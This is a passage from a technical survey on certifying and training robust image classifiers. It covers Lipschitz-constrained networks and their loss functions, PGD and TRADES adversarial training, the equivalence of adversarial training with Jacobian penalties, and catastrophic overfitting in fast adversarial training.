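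The same format makes the bound less exact. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4%, thousands of times more than the error from cutting off LipNeXt's exponential series. Brau and colleagues caution that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as in the final certificate.

Small errors matter because they multiply across layers, as the constants do. In Orthogonium's automated tests, the tolerance for singular values differing from 1 ranges from 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. An error of 0.005 in each of 30 layers could raise the network's constant by 16%, which would make its true certified radii 14% smaller than reported. Programming mistakes can cause larger errors. Boissin and colleagues found that the original code for Householder activations, a generalization of MaxMin, lacked a factor of 1/√2,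 so each activation layer had a constant of √2 instead of 1. For a network with ten such layers, the composition rule gives a bound of 32 instead of the assumed 1.

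## How Lipschitz-bounded networks are trained to keep wide margins

Wide margins have to come from the training loss, because constraining the layers does nothing to widen them. To certify the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, a 1-Lipschitz network must score the correct class √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20, above the next-highest class, but a network that gives every class almost the same score also satisfies the constraints. Brau and colleagues point out that a tighter estimate of the Lipschitz constant does not fix narrow margins, because training may have left the decision boundary close to the images.

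Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, converts the scores s into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), and equals −log p for the correct class. An ordinary network can lower this loss just by scaling up its scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the training set contains two examples with different labels, the Lipschitz constant must go to infinity as the loss goes to zero. In their test on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed near 99%.

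Plain cross-entropy suits a 1-Lipschitz network badly because the network cannot scale up its scores. Suppose it scores an image's correct class 0.34 above nine tied rivals. The certified radius is 0.24, well beyond the target, yet the correct class gets a probability of only 13.5%, barely above the 10% of a random guess. The cross-entropy gradient is therefore almost as large for this image as for a misclassified one.

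### Hinge loss, offset and temperature

The hinge loss ignores images that already have enough margin:

loss = max(0, m − margin).

Setting m = √2 · r targets a certified radius of r. The loss has the same gradient with respect to every margin below m and zero gradient for the others. If m is too small, training stops enlarging the margins before the certificates are useful. If m is too large, hardly any image reaches it, and minimizing the loss amounts to maximizing the average margin, which can mean sacrificing margin on difficult images to gain it on easy ones. The data also limit the achievable radii, because the certified radii of two images with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between them.

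In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues added √2 · r · L to every score except the correct class's before computing the cross-entropy loss, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and r is the size of the input change. The loss is then low only if the correct class would still have the highest score after the worst change of size r. L was not fixed, so training could lower the loss either by widening the margin or by reducing L. If r is too large, training mainly reduces L, which flattens the scores.

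In a 1-Lipschitz network, L is fixed and the offset is a constant u, which is 0.20 for the usual radius. The offset alone changes little because the scores are so close together. In the example above, it lowers the probability of the correct class from 13.5% to 11.3%. Prach and Lampert, who introduced AOL layers in 2022, therefore combined the offset with a temperature. In the convention of Béthune and colleagues, the temperature τ multiplies the scores before cross-entropy. (Other papers divide by it, so their values are the inverse.)

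With an offset of 0.20 and τ = 64, the image with a margin of 0.34 has a probability of 99.9% and gets almost no push, while an image with a margin of 0.10 has a probability of 0.02% and gets nearly the full push. The offset sets the margin at which the push fades, and the temperature sets how abruptly it fades. As τ grows, the loss divided by τ approaches a hinge loss with m = u. If τ is very low, all images get nearly equal pushes regardless of margin. If τ is high and there is no offset, the push fades soon after an image crosses the boundary, so its certificate stays small.

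### GloRo's "not certified" class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made the certificate part of the network's output. Their GloRo networks use ordinary layers and rely on the loss to keep the Lipschitz bound small. An extra class, written ⊥, stands for "not certified". Let j be the class with the highest score, and let Kⱼᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of its lead over class i. In the tighter of two versions, the extra score is

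s⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (sᵢ + ε · Kⱼᵢ).

If s⊥ is the highest score, the network declines to answer. Otherwise no change of size ε can alter its prediction.

For example, suppose an image of a cat scores 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 1.4 for truck. The cat and dog scores tend to rise and fall together, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.0 for cat's lead over dog and 1.4 for its lead over truck. At ε = 0.4, the value for dog is 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 and the value for truck is 1.4 + 0.56 = 1.96. The extra score, for ⊥, is the larger of the two. It is below 2.0, so the network certifies "cat". At ε = 0.5, the values are 2.0 and 2.1, so ⊥ scores higher than cat because of truck, even though dog has the second-highest original score.

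Training uses cross-entropy over all four scores, and ⊥ is never the correct answer. At ε = 0.5, the probabilities are 31% for cat, 19% for dog, 17% for truck and 34% for ⊥. Because the ⊥ score is computed from truck's score, training pushes truck down with a strength of 0.17 + 0.34 = 0.51, compared with 0.19 for dog. The gradient also reaches the constant K, so unnecessary steepness anywhere in the network raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 16 after GloRo training, compared with about 12 million after standard training.

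The formula has a weakness on misclassified images. If the correct class is in second place and sets s⊥, pushing ⊥ down also pushes the correct score down, which partly cancels the correction. Leino and colleagues got better results by separating the two aims:

loss = cross-entropy(original scores) + λ · KL(with ⊥ ‖ without ⊥).

The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much adding ⊥ changes the predicted probabilities and does not depend on the label. Increasing λ shifts the emphasis from correct predictions to predictions that the network can certify, whether or not they are correct.

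### EMMA's offset for every rival

Training with the extra class mainly widens the margin against one competing class at a time, the one with the second-highest score. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, found that this class often changes during training, so progress against one class can undo progress against another. In the first 100 epochs, the second-highest class changed from one epoch to the next for about 10% of images on CIFAR-10 and over 30% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

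Their loss, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), adds a separate offset, rᵢ · Kᵧᵢ, to the score of each rival i of the correct class y. The radius rᵢ is the one the network can currently certify against that rival, (sᵧ − sᵢ) / Kᵧᵢ, limited to the range from 0 to ε. In the cat example with ε = 0.5, the radii are 0.5 for dog and 0.43 for truck. The offsets are 0.5 and 0.6, which raise both rivals' scores to 2.0, equal to cat's. All three classes then have a probability of one third, and training pushes the dog and truck scores down equally.

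A rival class that outscores the correct class gets no offset, so training first focuses on classifying the image correctly. A rival already beyond the target radius gets the full ε · Kᵧᵢ and still scores below the correct class, so the loss pushes it down less strongly. EMMA therefore does not require the full radius before the network can classify the image. The gradient computation must treat rᵢ as a constant, because otherwise the offset would cancel any change in sᵢ and the loss would no longer depend on the rival's score.

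The improvement grew with the number of classes. Compared with GloRo's two-part loss, EMMA raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 to 1.0 on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 0.8 to 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. Chance variation between training runs could account for the smallest differences, but the pattern fits the explanation about changing rivals.

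### Logit annealing

All these losses aim for the same radius for every image, although some images lie too close to another class to reach it. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet's loss, which is meant to widen the margins of most images without using the network's limited capacity on a few very wide ones. It multiplies each image's cross-entropy with offset and temperature by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after both adjustments.

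With β = 5, for example, the factor is 0.59 at p = 0.1 but 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so the push on an image fades much faster once its margin passes the offset. Setting β to zero restores the earlier loss. If β is too large, the push fades before images reach the target margin.

### Can a 1-Lipschitz network match an unconstrained one?

Béthune and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy of certified networks, often blamed on the Lipschitz constraint, is largely due to the training loss. Their rescaling argument gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decisions as the original, though perhaps with tiny margins. A second argument gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same decisions and the best possible certificates. For a two-class problem, let f(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x cannot change its distance to the boundary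 by more than the distance moved, so f is 1-Lipschitz. The sign of f(x) gives the original decision, and its absolute value is exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

The Lipschitz constraint limits how steeply the score can change, but not the shape of the decision boundary. Béthune and colleagues illustrated this by training a small network to reproduce the distance function of a Koch snowflake, a shape with a nearly fractal outline. If the classes lie a minimum distance apart, some 1-Lipschitz network makes no errors. Leino and colleagues used a similar distance function to show that a single global constant can in principle certify any finite set of points that local constants can certify.

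These are existence proofs, and the ideal distance function depends on the unknown boundary of the best possible classifier. The proof for networks also relies on the approximation theorem of Anil and colleagues, which does not cover orthogonal matrices. However, Béthune and colleagues report that they had not found a function that networks with such matrices failed to approximate.

### Temperature as a control on the trade-off

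Béthune and colleagues define the mean certifiable robustness of a two-class network as the average of its certificates, counting those of misclassified examples as negative. With labels y = ±1, this is the average of y · f(x). The 1-Lipschitz function that maximizes this average is the one used to compute the Wasserstein distance between the classes, and it can be a very poor classifier. In their example, 20 points of each class alternate along a line, with gaps of 3 and 1 between neighbours. A boundary in the middle of every gap would classify all the points correctly with a radius of at least 0.5. But the function with the highest average rises by 3 across each wide gap and falls by at most 1 across each narrow one. Because it rises overall along the line, a single threshold classifies at most 52.5% of the points correctly.

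The temperature τ controls the trade-off between a large average margin and high accuracy. For two classes, cross-entropy weights each example's gradient in proportion to 1 / (1 + exp(τ · y · f(x))). At τ = 1, a misclassified example with y · f(x) = −0.5 gets only 1.65 times the weight of a correct one at +0.5, so training comes close to maximizing the average margin. At τ = 20, the ratio is about 22,000, so errors and examples near the boundary dominate.

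The hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein (HKR) loss, which Serrurier and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the choice explicit:

loss = −y · f(x) + α · max(0, m − y · f(x)).

The first term comes from optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, and the second is a hinge loss. At α = 0, minimizing the loss maximizes the average certificate, and as α grows, the hinge term dominates. For more than two classes, Béthune and colleagues replace y · f(x) with the margin.

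They used this loss to test how much a 1-Lipschitz network can learn. They gave the CIFAR-100 training images random labels, which a network can only memorize, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. It reached 99.9% training accuracy with cross-entropy at τ = 256 and 99.8% with HKR, so the constraint did not prevent it from fitting difficult data. Despite the nearly equal accuracy, certificates at 36/255 covered 38% of the training images with cross-entropy and 91% with HKR. On new images, both versions scored 1%, the level of chance.

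With correct labels, the trade-off appears on test images. Béthune and colleagues report that a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they tuned the loss for accuracy. In a separate experiment, they trained one architecture with 1.6 million parameters at six temperatures, without data augmentation. The table gives their results in percent, with PGD as the attack.

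| τ | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Attacked at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Attacked at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

Lowering the temperature τ from 8 to 4 raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by 12 points and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. Lowering it again to 2 raised certified accuracy by less than 2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. Below 2, both accuracies fell. The best temperature was 2 for a radius of 36/255 but 0.5 for 108/255. The best temperature also depends on the scale of the inputs, because storing pixels as 0–255 instead of 0–1 has the same effect on a 1-Lipschitz network as multiplying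 τ by 255.

Lower temperatures also made the certificates tighter. At 36/255, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack was about 22 points at τ = 8 and 2.5 points at τ = 0.25.

### Limits from finite data and optimization

Béthune and colleagues prove that the training loss of 1-Lipschitz networks converges to the test loss as the training set grows, but they give no rate. In their experiments, the temperature τ strongly affected how much networks benefited from more data. Going from 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images to all of them raised clean accuracy from 37.8% to 62.8% at τ = 8, but only from 33.8% to 40.6% at τ = 0.25. Networks trained at low temperatures need fewer examples, and their accuracy levels off sooner.

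More data sometimes reduced certified accuracy. At τ = 8, certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 9.2% with 2% of the images to 2.0% with all of them, while accuracy under attack rose from 22.7% to 38.8%. The certificates therefore captured much less of the network's robustness.

Béthune and colleagues also prove a bound on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of classifiers that answer only when the score exceeds a margin m. This dimension is the largest number of points that such classifiers can label in every possible way. The bound does not depend on the size of the network, and they conclude that designers can enlarge a network without risking overfitting if they choose m well. For images, the bound gives little protection because it grows like (1/m)^n for inputs of n numbers. For CIFAR-10 at m = 36/255, it has thousands of digits. The experiment with random labels also suggests that the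 protection is weak, since the HKR network memorized most of its training images with certificates of 36/255.

A 1-Lipschitz network can attain its minimum cross-entropy, which is above zero. At that minimum, individual examples still have nonzero gradients that cancel only on average, so Béthune and colleagues expect noisy gradients near the end of training. Networks trained at high temperatures also needed more epochs to converge.

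The starting temperature τ had little effect on the final result. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, one network started at τ = 1 and another at τ = 4, and were both moved to τ = 2. They reached 77.5% and 77.2% validation accuracy and gave the same prediction for 93.5% of the images. Gradually changing τ in one run could therefore replace a search over many runs. Wider networks had higher accuracy and larger certificates under every temperature schedule, so the loss determines a point on the trade-off curve between accuracy and certificate size, and the curve's position depends on the architecture.

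### Soft Lipschitz losses

Some methods add a penalty to the loss for violating the Lipschitz condition. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, trained a network φ that maps each image to a short list of numbers, its embedding. A prototype classifier assigns the image to the class of the nearest prototype, a learned example image. If a prediction is stable within a distance r in the embedding space and φ has a local Lipschitz constant L, it is also stable within r/L in the input space.

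For each training image x, they drew a neighbour x′ by adding Gaussian noise and added this penalty to the cross-entropy, with weight λ:

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² − L² ‖x − x′‖²).

A smaller target L does not necessarily increase r/L, because pulling the embeddings together also shrinks r. Cross-entropy counters this by spreading the classes apart. On MNIST, the penalty rose for the first 5 to 10 epochs as the embeddings spread out, then fell. Targets of about 0.7 or more had almost no effect because ordinary training already met them. Lowering the target from 0.032 to 0 also changed almost nothing.

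Increasing the weight λ reduced violations of the limit but also lowered accuracy. At a target of 0.032, raising λ from 1 to 100 on CIFAR-10 reduced the share of sampled pairs that violated the limit from 100% to 40%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 67.0%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, violations fell from 98% to 13% and accuracy from 76.4% to 30.7%. On MNIST, violations fell from 87% to 4%, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

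Khan and colleagues chose λ = 10, which left 95% of CIFAR-10 pairs in violation, with an average stretch of 0.081, or 2.5 times the target, so they describe their robustness results as empirical. With the prototype classifier, the average l2 change needed to alter a prediction rose from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST but stayed at 0.194 on CIFAR-10.

Sampling random neighbours is also a poor way to find the direction in which a network is steepest. If a linear map stretches one of 3,072 perpendicular directions by a factor of s and maps the rest to zero, its typical stretch in a random direction is only about s/55. A network can therefore satisfy the Lipschitz limit on nearly every sampled pair and still be far steeper in the direction that an attack would find.

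## How adversarial training works and why it lowers sensitivity near the data

Instead of the average loss on the training images, adversarial training minimizes the average of the highest loss that an attack within the budget could cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

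Here θ is the network's weights and L is the loss, usually cross-entropy. The inner maximization is an attack on one image, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered images. Solving the inner problem exactly could serve as a certificate. If the highest cross-entropy anywhere in the ball is below 0.69 (ln 2), the correct class keeps more than half the probability throughout the ball, so no change within the budget can alter the prediction.

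### One step of PGD training

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It treats the loss as linear inside the ball and takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

In an l-infinity ball, the steepest change moves each pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the 0–255 scale. One training step on a batch of images then goes as follows:

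1. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Raise each value by 2 if its derivative is positive and lower it by 2 if the derivative is negative.
4. Project the result back into the ball by resetting any value that is more than 8 from its original to the nearest allowed value.
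5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 six more times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels, and update the weights.

For example, a pixel value of 100 might start at 103. If its derivative is always positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection resets to 108. The seven attack steps and the weight update each need a forward and a backward pass, so adversarial training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

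The weight update treats δ as fixed, although different weights would lead the attack to a different δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and δ maximizes it exactly, because a weight update that lowers the loss at that δ then also lowers the inner maximum. Neither condition holds here, because ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

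### What the search can miss

PGD can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it, so training minimizes only a lower bound on that loss. To test how much PGD might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find much higher losses, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. The test cannot rule out peaks that are reached from very few starting points. If only one starting point in ten million led to such a peak, 100,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

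Longer searches found more adversarial examples. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, accuracy was 93.2% under a 40-step attack from one starting point and 89.3% under a 100-step attack from 20 starting points.

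### Separate terms for accuracy and stability

PGD training uses one loss to push for correct predictions and stable ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two aims. They split the robust error, the share of inputs that are misclassified or open to attack, into the clean error and the boundary error. The boundary error counts inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

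loss = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x′)).

D measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the clean image x and the altered image x′. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it as β and uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence for D. GloRo's loss has the same two-part structure, but its second term comes from a Lipschitz bound instead of a search.

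Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on the clean image and 0.5 on the attacked one. The accuracy term is −log 0.7 = 0.36 if the image shows a cat and −log 0.3 = 1.20 if it shows a dog. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.082 in both cases, so with β = 6 the stability term is 0.49. Because the stability term does not use the label, training can also apply it to unlabelled images.

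The attack in TRADES maximizes D, the change in the prediction. It cannot start at the clean image, where D and its gradient are both zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The search is essential. In their comparison, an earlier method that drew x′ by adding Gaussian noise instead reached 94.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.15% accuracy under PGD.

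The weight β controls the balance between the two aims. The table shows results in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a 20-step PGD attack and an l-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. With β = 6 and a larger network on CIFAR-10, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under the 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

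### From attacks to a penalty on slopes

Nothing in the min-max objective mentions slopes, but a short calculation shows that it penalizes them. For a small change δ, the loss is nearly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In an l-infinity ball, the FGSM change makes the second term as large as possible. The term is then ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, or ε‖g‖₁. In an l2 ball, the best δ points along g and gives ε‖g‖₂. In general,

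max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖*,

where ‖g‖* is the dual norm, the largest value that g · δ can take when δ has size 1.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, concluded that adversarial training with a small budget ε amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the slope of the loss at every training image. If the loss gives equal weight to the clean and attacked versions of each image, as in the early experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, the penalty has weight ε/2. Drucker and LeCun proposed the l2 version of this penalty in 1991, before the research on adversarial examples, to improve accuracy on new data. They called it double backpropagation.

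The slope of the loss depends on both the slope of the scores and how sensitive the loss is to the scores. By the chain rule, g = J(x)ᵀr, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the scores and r is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. For cross-entropy, r is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. Its length is at most √2, so ‖g‖₂ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the Jacobian. Training can reduce the penalty by flattening the scores, which shrinks J, or by making the network more confident, which shrinks r.

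Confidence can make the first-order penalty misleading. If a two-class network has a margin of 1.5 on an image, multiplying its scores by 10 leaves its robustness unchanged but shrinks r so much that the slope of the loss falls about 60,000-fold. The true worst-case loss does not have this flaw. If the decision boundary lies inside the ball, some point in the ball has a negative margin, and scaling up the scores increases the loss there.

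### A linear classifier worked out exactly

For a linear classifier, the worst change is the same at every point, so FGSM finds it exactly. Suppose the weights are w = (2, −1), the input is x = (1, 0.5) with label y = +1, and the l-infinity budget is 0.3. The score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. With a single score and labels ±1, the margin is y times the score, so it is also 1.5.

The most damaging change lowers the first input by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3. The attacked input is (0.7, 0.8), and the margin falls to 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. The drop of 0.9 equals ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3 × 3. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), rises from 0.20 to 0.44. The first-order formula gives 0.37 because it leaves out the upward curvature of the loss.

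The table shows how training on the attacked input reduces the slope. It compares one ordinary gradient step with one adversarial step, both with a learning rate of 0.1.

| | w | ‖w‖₁ | Clean margin | Attacked margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, −1) | 3 | 1.500 | 0.600 |
| Ordinary step | (2.018, −0.991) | 3.009 | 1.523 | 0.620 |
| Adversarial step | (2.025, −0.972) | 2.996 | 1.539 | 0.640 |

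Both steps widen the clean margin, but the ordinary step slightly increases the classifier's sensitivity to l-infinity changes, while the adversarial step slightly reduces it. Sensitivity falls in the adversarial step because the attack makes the second input larger than the first, so the update shrinks the second weight by more than it increases the first.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared this effect with l1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss, so its effect fades once the margin is wide. At a clean margin of 10, the same attack raises the logistic loss by less than 0.0001, while weight decay with a coefficient of 0.3 still adds 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained deep networks on MNIST with adversarial changes of 0.25, but l1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of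 just 0.0025 left the training error stuck above 5%.

### Equivalence with a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved a stronger result, which concerns the scores themselves. A ReLU network divides its input space into cells. Within a cell, the same units are active everywhere, so the network is exactly linear:

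F(x + δ) = F(x) + J(x)δ.

If the whole ball around x lies inside one cell, the distance between the clean and attacked scores is ‖J(x)δ‖. An attack that maximizes this distance over an l2 ball of radius ε reaches ε times the spectral norm of J(x). Training against this attack therefore penalizes the steepest slope of the scores at each training image. For other norms, the spectral norm is replaced by an operator norm, the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a change when the input and output are measured in their chosen norms.

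According to the theorem, each step of the attack multiplies the current change to the input by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, as in power iteration, the method that spectral normalization uses to estimate the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The two procedures become identical in the limit of infinite step size, because the projection then keeps only the direction of the latest gradient.

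This is a reason to take many attack steps. If the largest singular value is 10% larger than the second, one round of power iteration amplifies the steepest direction relative to the second by a factor of only 1.21, while ten rounds amplify it by 6.7. Roth and colleagues conclude that a single-step attack, like the input gradient itself, is generally a poor guide to the steepest direction.

The theorem's conditions differ from normal practice. A ball of the usual size can cross many cells, real attacks take small steps, and PGD training normally attacks the cross-entropy loss instead of the distance between scores. TRADES comes closer to meeting the last condition because its attack also compares clean and attacked outputs. For some pairs of norms, including l-infinity for the input and l2 for the scores, computing the operator norm is NP-hard. In those cases, the theorem equates two approximate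 searches, neither of which is guaranteed to find the steepest direction.

Roth and colleagues tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network. They compared adversarial training, a penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm at the training images, and a penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which limits slopes everywhere. They set the penalty strengths so that all three networks had the same clean accuracy. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty gave almost the same accuracy under attack, and both lowered the Jacobian's singular values at test images. The weight penalty barely changed the accuracy under attack or the singular values. Because this penalty was soft, the result does not apply to networks with a hard limit on every layer.

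They also found that in networks trained by either of the first two methods, the Jacobian stayed nearly constant out to the training budget, so the equivalence held well beyond a single cell. This flattening occurred only near the data, as adversarial training enlarged the cells around test images but had no effect on those around random points in the input space. Flatness near the data is enough for robustness, because a classifier's scores can be flat around each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes.

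### Penalizing slope and curvature directly

If adversarial training works by penalizing slopes, penalizing them directly should have the same effect with less computation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training one convolutional architecture with gradient penalties, single-step attacks and seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. Each gradient penalty had nearly the same effect on gradient size, accuracy and vulnerability as training with the corresponding attack. PGD training gave no better balance between accuracy and vulnerability than the other methods. But the test attacks could change each value by only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

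Gradient penalties did far worse in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues at the larger budget, where a network trained with one had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was 95.3%, the same as that of an ordinary network of the same design, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to change the network much. The result therefore does not show that a stronger penalty would fail.

A gradient penalty has a more basic limitation, which is that it controls the slope only at the image itself. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) adds a penalty on curvature. By the triangle inequality,

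|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ| + |g · δ|.

The first term on the right is the error of the linear approximation, and the second is the change that the approximation predicts. If both are small throughout the ball, the loss cannot rise much anywhere in it. The method searches for the δ with the largest approximation error and penalizes both terms there, each with its own weight. The search uses gradient steps, as PGD does, but needs fewer of them.

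### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step attacks would greatly reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, but they depend on the loss staying nearly linear across the ball. Suppose that in the FGSM direction the loss rises from 0.2 at the image to 3.0 at a distance of 4/255, then drops to 0.1 at 8/255. FGSM jumps to 8/255, where the loss is only 0.1, while PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak. Training on the FGSM example therefore doesn't penalize the peak. Mądry and colleagues saw networks overfit to FGSM examples and show no robustness to PGD.

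Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked this failure during training on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. For about the first 20 epochs, FGSM worked well, and the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong, Rice and Kolter had named this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

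Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending of the loss by its gradient alignment:

alignment = average of cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)),

where η is a random point in the ball. The alignment is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the ball, as it does for the linear classifier above, and about 0 if the gradients at different points are nearly perpendicular. It dropped sharply at the moment of collapse. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low alignment to FGSM training. It needs the gradient at only one random point per image, and it prevented the collapse even at large budgets.

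Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested an earlier remedy by Wong and colleagues, which starts FGSM from a random point in the ball. It extended the range of workable budgets from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the final accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled this out by moving every PGD example to a corner of the l-infinity cube, which removed that variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training.

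Random starts help by making the changes to the input smaller. With the recommended settings, the average l2 length of a change falls to that of an FGSM step of about 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts. With a full step of 8/255, it reached 36.4%. All three figures come from training with early stopping, which halts training before accuracy under PGD collapses.

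Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse over shorter intervals. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The average cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. A running average of the weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates remained robust throughout, at 44–46%.

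Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from this average to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. Since the loss hardly changes in that direction, its gradient does little to move the weights back toward the average.

Other recent explanations focus on what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger pattern. Here the trigger is the pattern the training attack leaves in the image. This comparison fits the jump in FGSM accuracy to 86.7%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely stops using features that several classes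 share. The measure of feature sharing and robust accuracy collapsed together, so the experiment does not show which caused the other.

*SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, reviews remedies that add random noise or adapt the attack's step size to each image. Pan's remedy combines single-step attacks with penalties on the difference between clean and attacked scores. It also checks accuracy under PGD on held-out images after every epoch, and resets the weights to their running average if that accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value.

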